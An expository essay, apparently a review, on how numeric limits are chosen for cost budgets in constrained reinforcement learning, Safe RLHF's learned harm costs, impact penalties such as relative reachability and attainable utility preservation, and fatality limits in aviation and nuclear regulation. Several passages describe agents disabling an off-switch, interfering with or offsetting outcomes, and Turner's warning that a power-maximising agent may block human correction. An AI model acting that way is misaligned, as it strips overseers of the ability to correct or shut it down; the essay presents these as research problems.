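Tightening the drone's budget from 2 centimetres to 0.5 raises the penalty weight about 55-fold. The weights apply to costs on a scale from 0 to 1, not to centimetres, but the ratio shows how steeply the penalty can rise as a limit tightens. At 2 centimetres the limit hardly matters, because a drone that ignores it overshoots by about that much. The lowest average overshoot any available controller can achieve is 0.44 centimetres, so a budget of 0.5 leaves almost no room. In the building, a budget fifteen times as strict raises the weight only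 about 3.4-fold.

When Pandit and colleagues set too low a cap on the weight (0.1) in the building test, discomfort stayed near 29 kelvin-hours a day, almost three times the budget.

The paper's own algorithm recalculates the weight each round from its current cost estimates, and staying under budget in earlier rounds never offsets a violation in the current one. In both tests, its total overshoot of the budget was 6 to 9 times smaller than that of two methods that adjust the weight according to past results.

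Pandit and colleagues chose the limit of 1.75 centimetres from within a range of meaningful budgets. They say the design of the task sets this range, which runs from the lowest overshoot the controllers can achieve to the overshoot of a drone that ignores the limit. Different controllers would change the range, even if the ceiling stayed the same.

A physical unit lets an outsider check the number. Someone who knows there is a shelf three centimetres above the target height can see that an average overshoot of 1.75 might be too much, because some flights will overshoot by more. To check a limit of 25 unsafe steps, they would first have to find out what happens in an unsafe step.

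### Limits learned from human judgements

A chatbot's answer may be harmful in ways that no formula captures, though people can often recognise the harm when they read the answer. Safe RLHF, a method that Dai and colleagues published in 2024, learns a cost function from people's judgements of harm. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the practice of training a language model on people's ratings of its answers.

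Li and colleagues, who build on the method, explain that its dataset keeps two kinds of judgement apart. People's preferences about helpfulness train a reward model, and their preferences about harmlessness train a cost model. If the cost model gives two answers the costs C₁ and C₂, the predicted probability that a person finds the first one less harmful is

1 / (1 + e^(C₁ − C₂)).

Training adjusts the costs until these predictions fit the labels. But comparisons alone can't provide a limit, because adding 10 to every cost leaves all the differences the same. The model could therefore rank every answer correctly without showing where harmful answers begin.

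The zero point comes from a second label, which records whether each answer is safe or unsafe. The method treats this label as a comparison with an imaginary borderline answer whose cost is 0. The predicted probability that a person calls an answer safe is 1 / (1 + e^C), where C is the answer's cost. This probability is 50 per cent at a cost of 0, about 12 per cent at a cost of 2 and about 88 per cent at −2. The budget caps the average learned cost at 0.

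Here the people who label the answers set the limit, guided by whatever instructions they receive, so no researcher has to choose a number like 25. The value judgement is instead made through the instructions and the choice of labellers, where it is harder to see.

In Safety Gym, a safe step has a cost of 0, so it can't offset an unsafe one. A learned cost can be negative for very harmless answers, which lets them offset harmful ones in the average. If a chatbot gives 90 answers with a cost of −1 and 10 with a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, which meets the limit even though one answer in ten is clearly harmful.

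Li and colleagues also point out that a cost model can rank every run correctly and still get the average wrong. Suppose the true budget is 20, and a robot has nine runs that cost 10 each and one disastrous run that costs 150. The true average is 24, which is over the budget. A model that scores each safe run −1 and the disaster +1 ranks all ten runs correctly, but its average is −0.8, so the robot appears safe.

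When Safe RLHF's way of learning costs was adapted to the three navigation tasks, the robots exceeded the true budgets of 20, 35 and 40, with average costs of 27, 42 and 51. On the Button task, the learned cost model correctly classified 82 per cent of runs as safe or unsafe, slightly more than the 80 per cent for the paper's own method, but the robot still exceeded the budget by 27 per cent. Classifying individual runs accurately therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will keep its average cost within budget.

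The remedy is to push the learned cost of unsafe runs above a margin of 1 instead of just above 0, so that bad runs weigh more in the average. The robots' average costs were then 18.5, 34.9 and 37.5, all within the budgets. The margin must also be chosen. On the Goal task, the cost was 28 without a margin and 16.5 with a margin of 2, but the robot earned less reward with the margin of 2. The algorithm can adjust the margin during training by comparing the share of runs it predicts to be unsafe with the share labelled unsafe.

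These robot experiments don't show that people can supply a budget. A program generated the labels from the true costs and the true limit, so the method recovered a number that the researchers had already chosen. Real labellers make mistakes and disagree. When Li and colleagues made 30 per cent of the labels wrong on the Goal task, the costs their method learned were no closer to the true costs than the standard method's were.

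They also ran a preliminary test on a small language model with the human labels from the Safe RLHF dataset. An AI judge preferred their model's answers for harmlessness in 82.1 per cent of comparisons, against 76.5 per cent for Safe RLHF, while helpfulness was almost the same. The average learned cost was about −3 for both. A model trained with PPO, which has no cost limit, averaged −0.57, so it also met a limit of 0. In this test, that limit was too lenient to distinguish a model trained for harmlessness from one that wasn't.

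### Do the numbers only serve to compare algorithms?

Researchers can argue that nobody gets hurt in a simulation and that the cost budgets exist only to compare algorithms. *Safety Gym*, OpenAI's 2019 announcement of the benchmark, presents it as a standardised method of comparison. For that purpose, it matters more that everyone uses the same budget than that the budget is well justified.

The choice of budget can change which method ranks higher. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that exceeds the budget below every agent that meets it. Under this rule, the adapted Safe RLHF method ranks above Li and colleagues' own method on the Walker2d task when the budget is 5, because both meet it and the adapted method earns more reward. When the budget is 20, the adapted method's average cost is 20.4, so it ranks below Li and colleagues' method even though it still earns more reward. On the Push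 task, the agent trained on the true costs fails at a budget of 35 and passes at 20, while Li and colleagues' method does the opposite. Most of these margins are small enough to be due to chance, but they still change the ranking because the cutoff is strict.

A fairer comparison would test each algorithm at several budgets, as Pandit and colleagues did with their own method. Readers could then see which algorithm performs best under strict limits and which performs well only under loose ones. With policies that accept any budget, researchers could run these tests without training a new agent for each limit.

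If 25 is only a test setting, as this defence holds, then meeting it shows only that an algorithm can keep an agent within a set limit, which doesn't prove that the agent's behaviour is safe. Researchers don't always make this distinction. Zhang and Guo motivate their work with helicopters and autonomous vehicles and define d as the maximum tolerance for safety violations, but they take its value from Safety Gym, which didn't base it on how many violations anyone would tolerate.

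The defence also does not cover a language model that a company trains with a learned limit and then releases. The zero line affects which answers real users receive, so the company would have to justify what it told its labellers, how it chose them and why it limited only the average.

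## How the weight on an impact penalty is set

A cost budget covers only the harms that somebody has labelled or written into the cost function. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of an AI that kicks a credit card under the fridge while crossing a room, because its designer didn't think to penalise kicking credit cards. Nobody can list every such harm. An impact penalty needs no such list because it deducts reward for changing the world in general, but the designer has to decide how much to deduct per unit of change.

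### Why penalise change in general

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) is about very powerful AI. An AI told to filter spam could shut down the internet, and one told to cure a woman's cancer could kill every cell in her body. The designer could add "and don't kill anyone", but a more powerful AI has more ways to do harm, so the list of exceptions would have to keep growing. Disasters like these all involve large changes to the world, so an AI that changes very little should be much safer, even if its goal is badly written.

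A flat ban on irreversible change would be too strict. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares an agent that has to cross a room with one that has to make an omelette. The first can walk around a vase and lose only a little time, but the second has to break eggs. With a suitable weight, the penalty outweighs the small gain from walking through the vase but not the large reward for the omelette.

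### Utility minus a weighted penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein write the AI's objective as

U = u − μR,

where u scores the AI's success at its task, R measures its impact and μ is the weight. They require u to have an upper bound that is fairly easy to approach. If u cannot exceed 1, the AI can't justify an enormous impact by making a trillion paperclips, because any impact with μR above 1 costs more than complete success is worth.

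"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" measures impact against a world in which the AI was never turned on. In its thought experiment, the start signal passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, which makes that world possible. One version of the penalty, R, describes the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is then the largest difference that turning on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values. R is meant to have no upper limit, but a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so an AI that had already reached the maximum could do further damage without increasing the penalty.

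This example uses λ, the more common symbol, for the weight. A robot can take a short route, which earns 1 and has a penalty of 0.5, take a long route, which earns 0.9 and has a penalty of 0.1, or do nothing, which earns 0 and has no penalty. The three options score 1 − 0.5λ, 0.9 − 0.1λ and 0. The long route scores higher than the short one if λ is above 0.25 and higher than doing nothing if λ is below 9, so the robot chooses the long route for any weight between 0.25 and 9.

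That range is right if the short route breaks a vase. If the short route only moves a chair that nobody minds moving, a weight below 0.25 would be better. If both routes injure someone, the weight should be above 9. The rewards and penalties are the same in all three cases, so choosing the right range requires knowing which changes are harmful.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure impact by the situations that an action puts out of reach. The method has three steps:

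1. Choose a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing.
2. For every possible state of the world, work out how easily the agent could reach it from the baseline and from the current state. Reachability is 1 for the state the agent is already in and 0 for one it can never reach. In the discounted version, it shrinks with every step the journey takes.
3. Add up all the losses of reachability, ignore the gains, and divide by the number of states.

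In symbols, the penalty is

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline → s) − R(current → s), 0),

where N is the number of states and R here stands for reachability. The agent's reward at each step is its task reward minus βd, where β is the weight.

Suppose a room containing a box has ten possible arrangements, all reachable if the agent does nothing. If pushing the box against a wall leaves eight reachable, the relative reachability penalty is 0.2. If pushing it into a corner leaves four, the penalty is 0.6. A cruder measure depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, so it gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. In a test where the agent had to push a box out of its way, relative reachability kept the box out of the corner with every baseline, while the cruder measure failed to do so with any of them.

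To set β, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty in each test and kept the one that performed best. They scored performance with a function, hidden from the agent, that represented the designer's true preferences, including safe behavior. This is a reasonable way to compare penalties at their best, but it doesn't help a designer who needs an impact penalty, because nobody can write that function down.

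### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) generalises the idea from reaching states to achieving goals. Its method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its real task. These goals can be random, with each one assigning every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The agent learns how much total reward it could earn on each auxiliary goal if it pursued that goal from now on, and AUP penalises actions that change these amounts.

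If Q_i(s, a) is the amount attainable on goal i after action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step, then

Penalty = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Scale = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

AUP reward = task reward − λ × Penalty / Scale.

Suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals and could score 6 on the first and 4 on the second if it waits. Pushing a crate changes these scores to 3 and 5. The penalty is the sum of the changes, 3 + 1 = 4, and the scale is 6 + 4 = 10, so the scaled penalty is 0.4. With a weight of 0.67, the push reduces the agent's reward by about 0.27.

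The scale term sets the unit in which the penalty is measured. Without it, multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by ten would make the penalty for the same action ten times as large. A scaled penalty of 1 means a change as large as the agent's entire ability to achieve its auxiliary goals. The designer can instead scale by the penalty for some mild action, which then counts as 1. With either unit, λ still depends on the task reward. If the designer doubles every task reward, λ must also double to keep the agent's behavior the same.

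AUP also penalises gains in ability. An agent that is about to be shut down can achieve far more if it disables its off-switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

### Which weights worked in the gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, which are simulated worlds made of squares. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square in four of them and for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt in the fifth. Each world also has one side effect, which subtracts 2 from a performance score that the agent never sees. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome. The penalised agents used a weight of 0.67, except the relative reachability agent, which used 0.2.

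| Agent | Keeps crate out of corner | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves off-switch alone | Doesn't put rescued vase back | Lets a pallet reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP with planning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP without planning | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, compared with starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
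| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The agent that learns without planning ahead caused side effects again in the crate world when the weight, λ, was small. When λ was above 1, it never reached the goal in any world that had one. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't earn anything on its auxiliary goals. The penalty for that last move therefore equals the scale it is divided by, which makes the scaled penalty exactly 1 and leaves the agent with a reward of 1 − λ. When λ is above 1, that reward is negative, so finishing the task is worse than doing nothing.

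This upper limit depends on the value the test assigns to the goal, so if the goal were worth 5, the limit would be 5. It doesn't measure how harmful a crate in a corner is.

No single weight suited this agent in every world. In the off-switch world, the agent can reach its goal only by disabling the switch, so it should leave the task unfinished. It did that only at weights above 1, which made it useless in the other worlds. The planning agent passed all five tests at a weight of 0.67 because it measured the effect of disabling the switch properly.

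Five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects in the crate world. A crate stuck in a corner rules out many states at once, and almost any random goal gives some reward for those states. Turner and colleagues take the result as evidence that an agent's ability to achieve one goal is correlated with its ability to achieve others. Without that correlation, the designer would have needed a huge number of random goals before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects". The evidence comes from worlds with only a few dozen states, and the penalty counts a harm only if the harm changes what the agent itself can achieve.

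### What the agent's actions are compared with

The choice of baseline can matter more than the weight. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. If the penalty compares the world with its starting state, eating the sushi counts as an irreversible change, so the agent takes the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it, which researchers call interference. With this baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 on a scale where 1 is ideal, even at the best of the eight weights. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. The agent could reach its goal equally fast with or without touching the sushi, so even a small penalty could be enough to make it interfere.

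Comparing the world with one in which the agent never acted removes this incentive but creates another. In a second test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the comparison world, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to make the two worlds match again, which is called offsetting. The agent with no penalty scored 0.98, and several penalised agents scored 0.

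Turner and colleagues proposed a third baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. Each action then incurs a penalty only once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing its work later. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a version of this baseline when they revised their paper, and both measures performed well with it in the sushi, vase and box tests.

The stepwise comparison can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the new baseline. The error can be large, as in the off-switch example. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.996. The penalty for disabling the switch one step before the deadline is 1, because the agent could still disable it on the next step.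 Compared with being shut down, the penalty would be 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250. The solution is to simulate several steps of inaction after each option and compare the results, which requires a model of the world.

Doing nothing isn't always harmless either. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car on a winding road crashes if the driver does nothing. If impact is measured against that crash, spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty. Following the road would be a better baseline, but someone who knows what normal driving is has to specify it.

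### Starting high and lowering the weight

An obvious way to set the weight is to start with it so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Turner and colleagues suggest that this reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. It works well in the example with two routes, where a designer who starts at 16 and keeps halving the weight gets to 8, and the robot takes the long route.

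Armstrong and Levinstein had already considered this procedure and didn't think it especially safe, because the designer doesn't know how fast to lower the weight. The AI might do nothing for a million steps and then jump past the safe range into dangerous behaviour.

If the long route's penalty is 0.44 instead of 0.1, the robot takes that route only when the weight is between about 1.67 and 2.05. A designer who starts at 10 and keeps halving the weight will skip this range, going from 2.5, where the robot does nothing, to 1.25, where it takes the short route. If the penalty is 0.47, no weight makes the robot take the long route, so smaller steps don't help. As the weight falls, the robot goes from doing nothing to taking the short route, and a designer who checks only whether the robot has arrived will stop there.

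Armstrong and Levinstein think the central problem is that no weight is safe. People might report and discuss the mere fact that a powerful AI had acted, which could affect economic policy or future AI research. If the AI can predict such effects, every useful action has a large impact, so the AI must either do nothing or be dangerous. They therefore look for ways to exempt the effects people want. For example, the penalty could ignore the content of a message the AI sends but cover everything else it does, though the message could then be dangerous.

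Lowering the weight is safe under some conditions. Suppose that task scores run from 0 to 1, that one acceptable plan scores 0.4 with a penalty of I, and that every dangerous plan has a penalty of at least 10I. The agent prefers the acceptable plan to doing nothing if the weight is below 0.4/I. It prefers that plan to any dangerous one if the weight is above 0.6/(9I), because a dangerous plan can score at most 0.6 more and has at least 9I more penalty. The top of this range is six times the bottom, so a designer who starts above the range and keeps halving the weight can't skip it.

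The condition depends mostly on the factor of ten, which is a claim about harm. To check it, someone has to identify the dangerous plans and confirm that the impact measure gives them all large penalties. The designer therefore needs some knowledge of harm, though less than a complete list of harms would require. The condition also covers only one agent. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact, even if each one has a suitable weight.

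### Tests in larger worlds

Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, based on the Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain cells, and the side-effect score measures how much it disturbs green patterns unrelated to its task. At the time, Wainwright and Eckersley judged that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before these methods could work in large, changing worlds.

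In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) adapted AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. They used only one auxiliary goal. A neural network learned to compress each view of the game into a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The table compares AUP with PPO trained without a penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's |
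|---|---|---|
| Build cells, easier version | 28% | Higher |
| Build cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Build cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | Similar |

The results depend on which worlds the computer generates. In a separate set of runs on the easiest task, AUP with the same settings had just over half of PPO's side effects, instead of 28 per cent. Using more auxiliary goals also made the results worse, though it had improved them in the gridworlds, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why.

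The weight was set by experiment on the easiest task and then used for all four. It rose from 0.001 to 0.1 during training. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. This version of AUP has no scale term, so a weight of 0.1 here can't be compared with 0.67 in the gridworlds, and a weight that works in one set-up gives a designer little guidance for another.

The weight rose during training because an agent that faces a large penalty from the start stops attempting the task before learning it. This schedule has the same drawback as a cost budget that starts loose. The advice to start high is about choosing the final weight, so it doesn't conflict with raising the weight during training.

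Even the score in SafeLife depends on a choice about what matters, because it counts green cells and ignores others. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), which also uses SafeLife, notes that it is hard to define a side-effect measure that applies in many settings.

### A weight based on when people will correct the agent

Turner and colleagues loosely interpreted λ in 2019 as the designer's belief about how wrong the task reward might be. Turner's thesis makes a related idea precise. Suppose that the agent doesn't know its true objective, and that at each step there is a probability p that a person will reveal it. Until then, the best the agent can do is maximise

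(1 − p) × (average reward now) + p × (average value attainable later),

with both averages taken over all the objectives the person might have. It also has to discount the future more heavily, by an extra factor of 1 − p per step.

Here the weight depends on how soon people correct the agent, which a designer could estimate. If they usually correct it after about 10 steps, p is 0.1, and keeping options open has a weight of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, relative to immediate reward. If they usually correct it after about 100 steps, the weight is about 0.01.

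The designer still has to list the possible objectives and say how likely each one is, which brings back part of the original problem. The formula also rewards the agent for being able to achieve more, whereas AUP penalises change in either direction. Turner warns that an agent that maximises its own power may prevent people who share its environment from correcting it.

### Choosing a failure rate instead of a weight

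Designers can also leave the weight to an algorithm and specify the result they want. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust a setting that makes a system more cautious or more aggressive, according to how its recent decisions turned out. Like the methods that adjust a penalty weight to meet a cost budget, theirs takes the target as given. After each decision, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the setting:

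new λ = old λ + η(ε − ℓ).

Here a higher λ means more aggressive decisions, ε is the target for the average loss, and η controls the size of the adjustments. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, each success raises λ by 0.005 and each complete failure lowers it by 0.095, so λ stays level overall if there is one failure for every 19 successes.

The method comes with a guarantee. After t decisions, the average loss is at most

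ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t,

where λ₁ is the starting value and λ_safe is a setting cautious enough to bring the average loss down to the target within K steps. If λ₁ is 0.5 above λ_safe, η is 0.1 and K is 5, the bound is ε + 10/t. With a target of 5 per cent, that is 15 per cent after 100 decisions and 6 per cent after 1,000. The guarantee holds even if the system's predictions are poor or an adversary chooses the events.

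The method works only if a safe setting exists. Lekeufack and colleagues say this is not certain in general, and that establishing it takes knowledge of the particular field. For example, if a robot can't avoid collisions even at its most cautious setting, adjusting the setting won't make it safe.

In one test, a simulated robot had to find its way through pedestrians from a recorded video. Here λ was the weight on a penalty for getting close to people, so higher values meant more caution. The target was an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person. With η at 100 or more, the robot crossed in 16 to 17 seconds and hit nobody. With η at 50, it collided with someone but still met the target, with an average distance of 3.3 metres, because a long stretch far from people can offset a moment of contact in the average.

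In another simulation, a robot picked items off a conveyor belt, and the algorithm adjusted the belt's speed to keep failed grasps at or below 5 per cent. The chance of failure was 0.2 times the speed, so the ideal speed was 0.25. Without this formula, the algorithm did as well as a method that had it. A limit on the average suits this task better, because a factory can tolerate a few dropped items if it knows how many to expect.

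A second version of the method lets a designer with test data choose a setting before deployment. It picks the most aggressive setting whose average loss on n test cases is at most ε − (1 − ε)/n, where ε is the target. With 100 cases and a target of 5 per cent, the limit is 4.05 per cent, so the setting may fail in at most four cases. The expected loss on the next case is then at most 5 per cent, if that case resembles the test cases and more aggressive settings never reduce the loss. The mathematics determines the small safety margin but not the 5 per cent target.

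Lekeufack and colleagues call ε a pre-defined risk level, and *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024), which applies the theory to systems with several agents, calls it user-defined. A failure rate is easier to discuss than a penalty weight, because a factory manager can say what 5 per cent of dropped items would cost. But the system also needs a loss function, so someone has to define failure and be able to observe it afterwards. To tune an impact penalty this way, people would have to check the agent's work for side effects and score them. They could do this for broken vases, but the method learns from failures only after they happen, which is too late if a single failure would be a catastrophe.

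## Fatality limits drawn from accident records and surveys

Regulators who limit deaths start from deaths that have already happened, often in unrelated activities, or from what people say they would accept, because they can't use volunteers to test a limit such as how often an airliner may crash.

### One failure in a billion flight-hours

The aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how British regulators arrived at it. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and roughly estimated that failures of the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. Such failures should therefore cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Checking every possible failure against that total was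 impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions, meaning ways for its systems to fail that would normally destroy it and kill many people. They gave each condition an equal share:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

Only the accident rate comes from records. The Joint Aviation Authorities' *AMJ 25.1309*, the older European guidance, cites historical evidence for it. The tenth was a rough estimate, and the figure of 100 was an assumption that made the analysis manageable. The derivation also assumes that the accident rate of the time was an acceptable starting point, which accident records cannot show.

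The limit applies to each failure condition separately, which is easy to miss in secondary accounts such as the one by Koessler and colleagues. If every aircraft had 100 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, airlines flying a total of 50 million hours a year would expect five catastrophic failures a year rather than one every twenty years. The FAA also says that its numbers are not goals for the accident rate.

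A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so manufacturers can't test for compliance directly. Instead, they calculate the crash rate from the failure rates of parts. Suppose an aircraft crashes only if two pumps fail in the same hour, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of a crash in that hour is 1 in 10 billion. But if one in every thousand failures of the first pump also disables the second, perhaps through a shared pipe, the chance is about 1 in 100 million, which is ten times the limit of 1 in a billion.

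For this reason the FAA asks manufacturers to look for common causes and generally does not accept a calculation alone. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. The FAA also considers it infeasible to put numbers on the chance of crew errors, so the calculation leaves out part of the danger of flying.

### A thousandth of the risks people already run

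The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tied its safety goals to background risk, the risk people already face from other causes. For an average person near a nuclear power plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For the population in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes.

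If 1 person in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, the accident goal is 1 in 2 million a year. If 1 in 500 dies of cancer each year, the cancer goal is 1 in 500,000. Both goals change with the background risk. If safer cars halved the number of accidental deaths, a plant that had just met the accident goal would have to halve its own risk to keep meeting it.

Death statistics provide the scale here, but they could not show which fraction to choose. During the consultation, many industry commenters argued for 1 per cent instead of 0.1. The goals became a policy statement in 1986 and were never a regulation, but they influenced the guidelines the NRC uses when it considers requiring safety improvements at existing plants.

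### Where the British bands come from

The British limits divide risk into three bands: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) gives a reason for each boundary.

| Risk of death per year | What it applies to | HSE's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit for workers | About the most that any large group of workers ordinarily accepts; only fishermen and small groups such as divers exceed it |
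| 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit for a member of the public, from any one large plant | Ten times lower than the limit for workers; about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for a member of the public near a new nuclear power station | A public inquiry proposed it, and new stations could broadly achieve it |
| 1 in 1 million | Border of the broadly acceptable band | About the risk of electrocution at home, which doesn't change how people behave |

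HSE wrote that the need for at least a factor of ten between the limits for workers and the public "seems clear", but it did not calculate that factor. It noted the match with traffic deaths as a coincidence. Michael Barnes, who led the inquiry into the proposed Hinkley Point C nuclear station, suggested a limit of 1 in 100,000. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for industry in general and adopted Barnes's figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations only, partly because they could meet it. Feasibility therefore influenced the benchmark, much as it influenced the cost budgets that researchers matched to the difficulty of a task.

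The upper limits rarely force anyone to act. HSE put the death rate in agriculture, forestry and related work at about 1 in 13,000 a year for 1999/2000, far below the limit for workers, though an average can hide more dangerous jobs within an industry. HSE explains that it derived the limits for the activities that are hardest to control, and that public concern about a hazard usually matters more than the limit.

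Secondary sources also differ on the unit. Koessler and colleagues give the British limits for nuclear risk "per plant-year", whereas HSE gives them per person per year. The two are equivalent for someone who lives near a single plant, but someone near three plants could face three times the risk if the limit applies to each plant separately. "Per plant-year" could also suggest that a plant may kill somebody once in 10,000 years. If 20,000 people each face a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, an average of two will die each year while the plant stays within the individual limit. Misuse of such targets is common enough to be the subject of a paper by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

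Counting deaths rather than years of life lost is also a choice. HSE estimated that a fatal cancer caused by radiation typically shortens life by about 15 years, compared with 35 for a fatal accident. If HSE had counted years of life lost, a radiation death would have counted as 15/35, or about 0.43, of an accidental death. It counted the two equally and acknowledged that this exaggerates the danger from radiation.

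### Starr's inference from everyday risks

Regulators who compare a new risk with existing ones need to know which existing risks people accept. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer this from statistics. He assumed that society had reached, by trial and error, a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities, so current death rates would show how much risk people accept.

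Starr estimated the deaths per person-hour of exposure for activities such as hunting, skiing, driving, flying and using electricity. He measured the benefit of each activity in dollars. For a voluntary activity, he used what the average participant spent on it, and for an involuntary one, what it contributed to a person's income.

Starr concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones with the same benefit. He also found that accepted risk rose with roughly the third power of the benefit, so people accepted about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He counted only deaths and said that a fuller analysis would include disabilities and other costs.

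The gap between voluntary and imposed risk depends on whether risk is measured per year or per hour of exposure. HSE put the risk of five hours' solo rock climbing every weekend at 1 in 100 a year, which is 100 times its limit for a member of the public. Per hour of exposure, the climber's risk is about 1 in 26,000. Somebody who spends the whole year beside a plant that just meets the limit has an hourly risk of about 1 in 88 million, so the climber's is about 3,400 times as high. Starr's factor of 1,000 therefore can't simply be applied to limits stated per year.

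### Asking people what they would accept

In *Revealed Preferences*, their 1975 comments on Starr's work, Otway and Cohen distinguish two ways to find out what risks a society accepts: analysing recorded statistics and surveying people. Surveys measure what researchers call expressed preferences.

In the best-known early survey, reported in *How safe is safe enough*, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns and skiing. Participants rated risks and benefits on scales where 10 stood for the least risky or least beneficial item and 20 meant twice that risk or benefit. They also judged whether each risk was acceptable and, if it wasn't, how many times safer the activity needed to be. If someone rated an activity's risk at 60 and wanted it to be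 three times safer, the acceptable level was 20.

The participants considered most of the current risks too high. They also saw little connection between an activity's risk and its benefit. Once the researchers adjusted the risks to the levels participants called acceptable, more beneficial activities had higher risks.

This finding agrees with Starr that people will trade risk for benefit, but it contradicts his assumption that society has already struck an acceptable balance. The contradiction isn't conclusive, because Starr used counts of deaths and the survey used people's impressions of risk. Somebody who greatly overestimates the danger of nuclear power may call it too high yet might accept the true risk if they knew it. But people may put up with a risk only because they underestimate it, and Starr's method would count that as acceptance.

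The studies also conflict on why people treat imposed risks differently. Starr attributed the difference to whether people had chosen the risk. Fischhoff and colleagues had participants rate nine features of each risk, including how voluntary, familiar, controllable and dreaded it was. Many of these features went together, since people tend to know the risks they choose and feel able to control them. The difference Starr found could therefore reflect control or familiarity as much as choice.

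If choice is what counts, a regulator should be stricter about any risk that people can't refuse. But if familiarity explains the gap, a new technology might deserve a looser limit once people are used to it, even if they still have no choice. The survey doesn't establish which of these a regulator ought to follow, because it records the attitudes of 76 people from one organisation, and attitudes alone don't show whether familiarity is a good reason to allow more deaths.

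### Cost-benefit analysis below the limit

Employers whose risks are under the upper limit must still reduce them as far as is "reasonably practicable". Under a test from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*, this means they must take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would avert. In most cases HSE expects employers to follow established good practice, but large investments may require calculating this comparison.

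That requires a value per statistical life, which HSE calls the value of preventing a fatality. In 2001 it used about £1 million, a figure the transport department applied to road safety. This means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, not that a particular person's life is worth £1 million. If 100,000 people each paid £10 for such a reduction, they would spend £1 million and prevent one death on average.

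Suppose 10,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance a year of being killed by an accident there. A new barrier would halve the risk, preventing 0.1 deaths a year, or two deaths over 20 years. At £1 million per death prevented, and ignoring any adjustment for time, the benefit is £2 million. If the barrier costs £5 million, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under the British test, the company can decline to install it only by showing that paying 2.5 times the benefit is grossly disproportionate, and HSE sets no fixed ratio at which that happens. The company can't meet the test just by saying that it can't afford the barrier.

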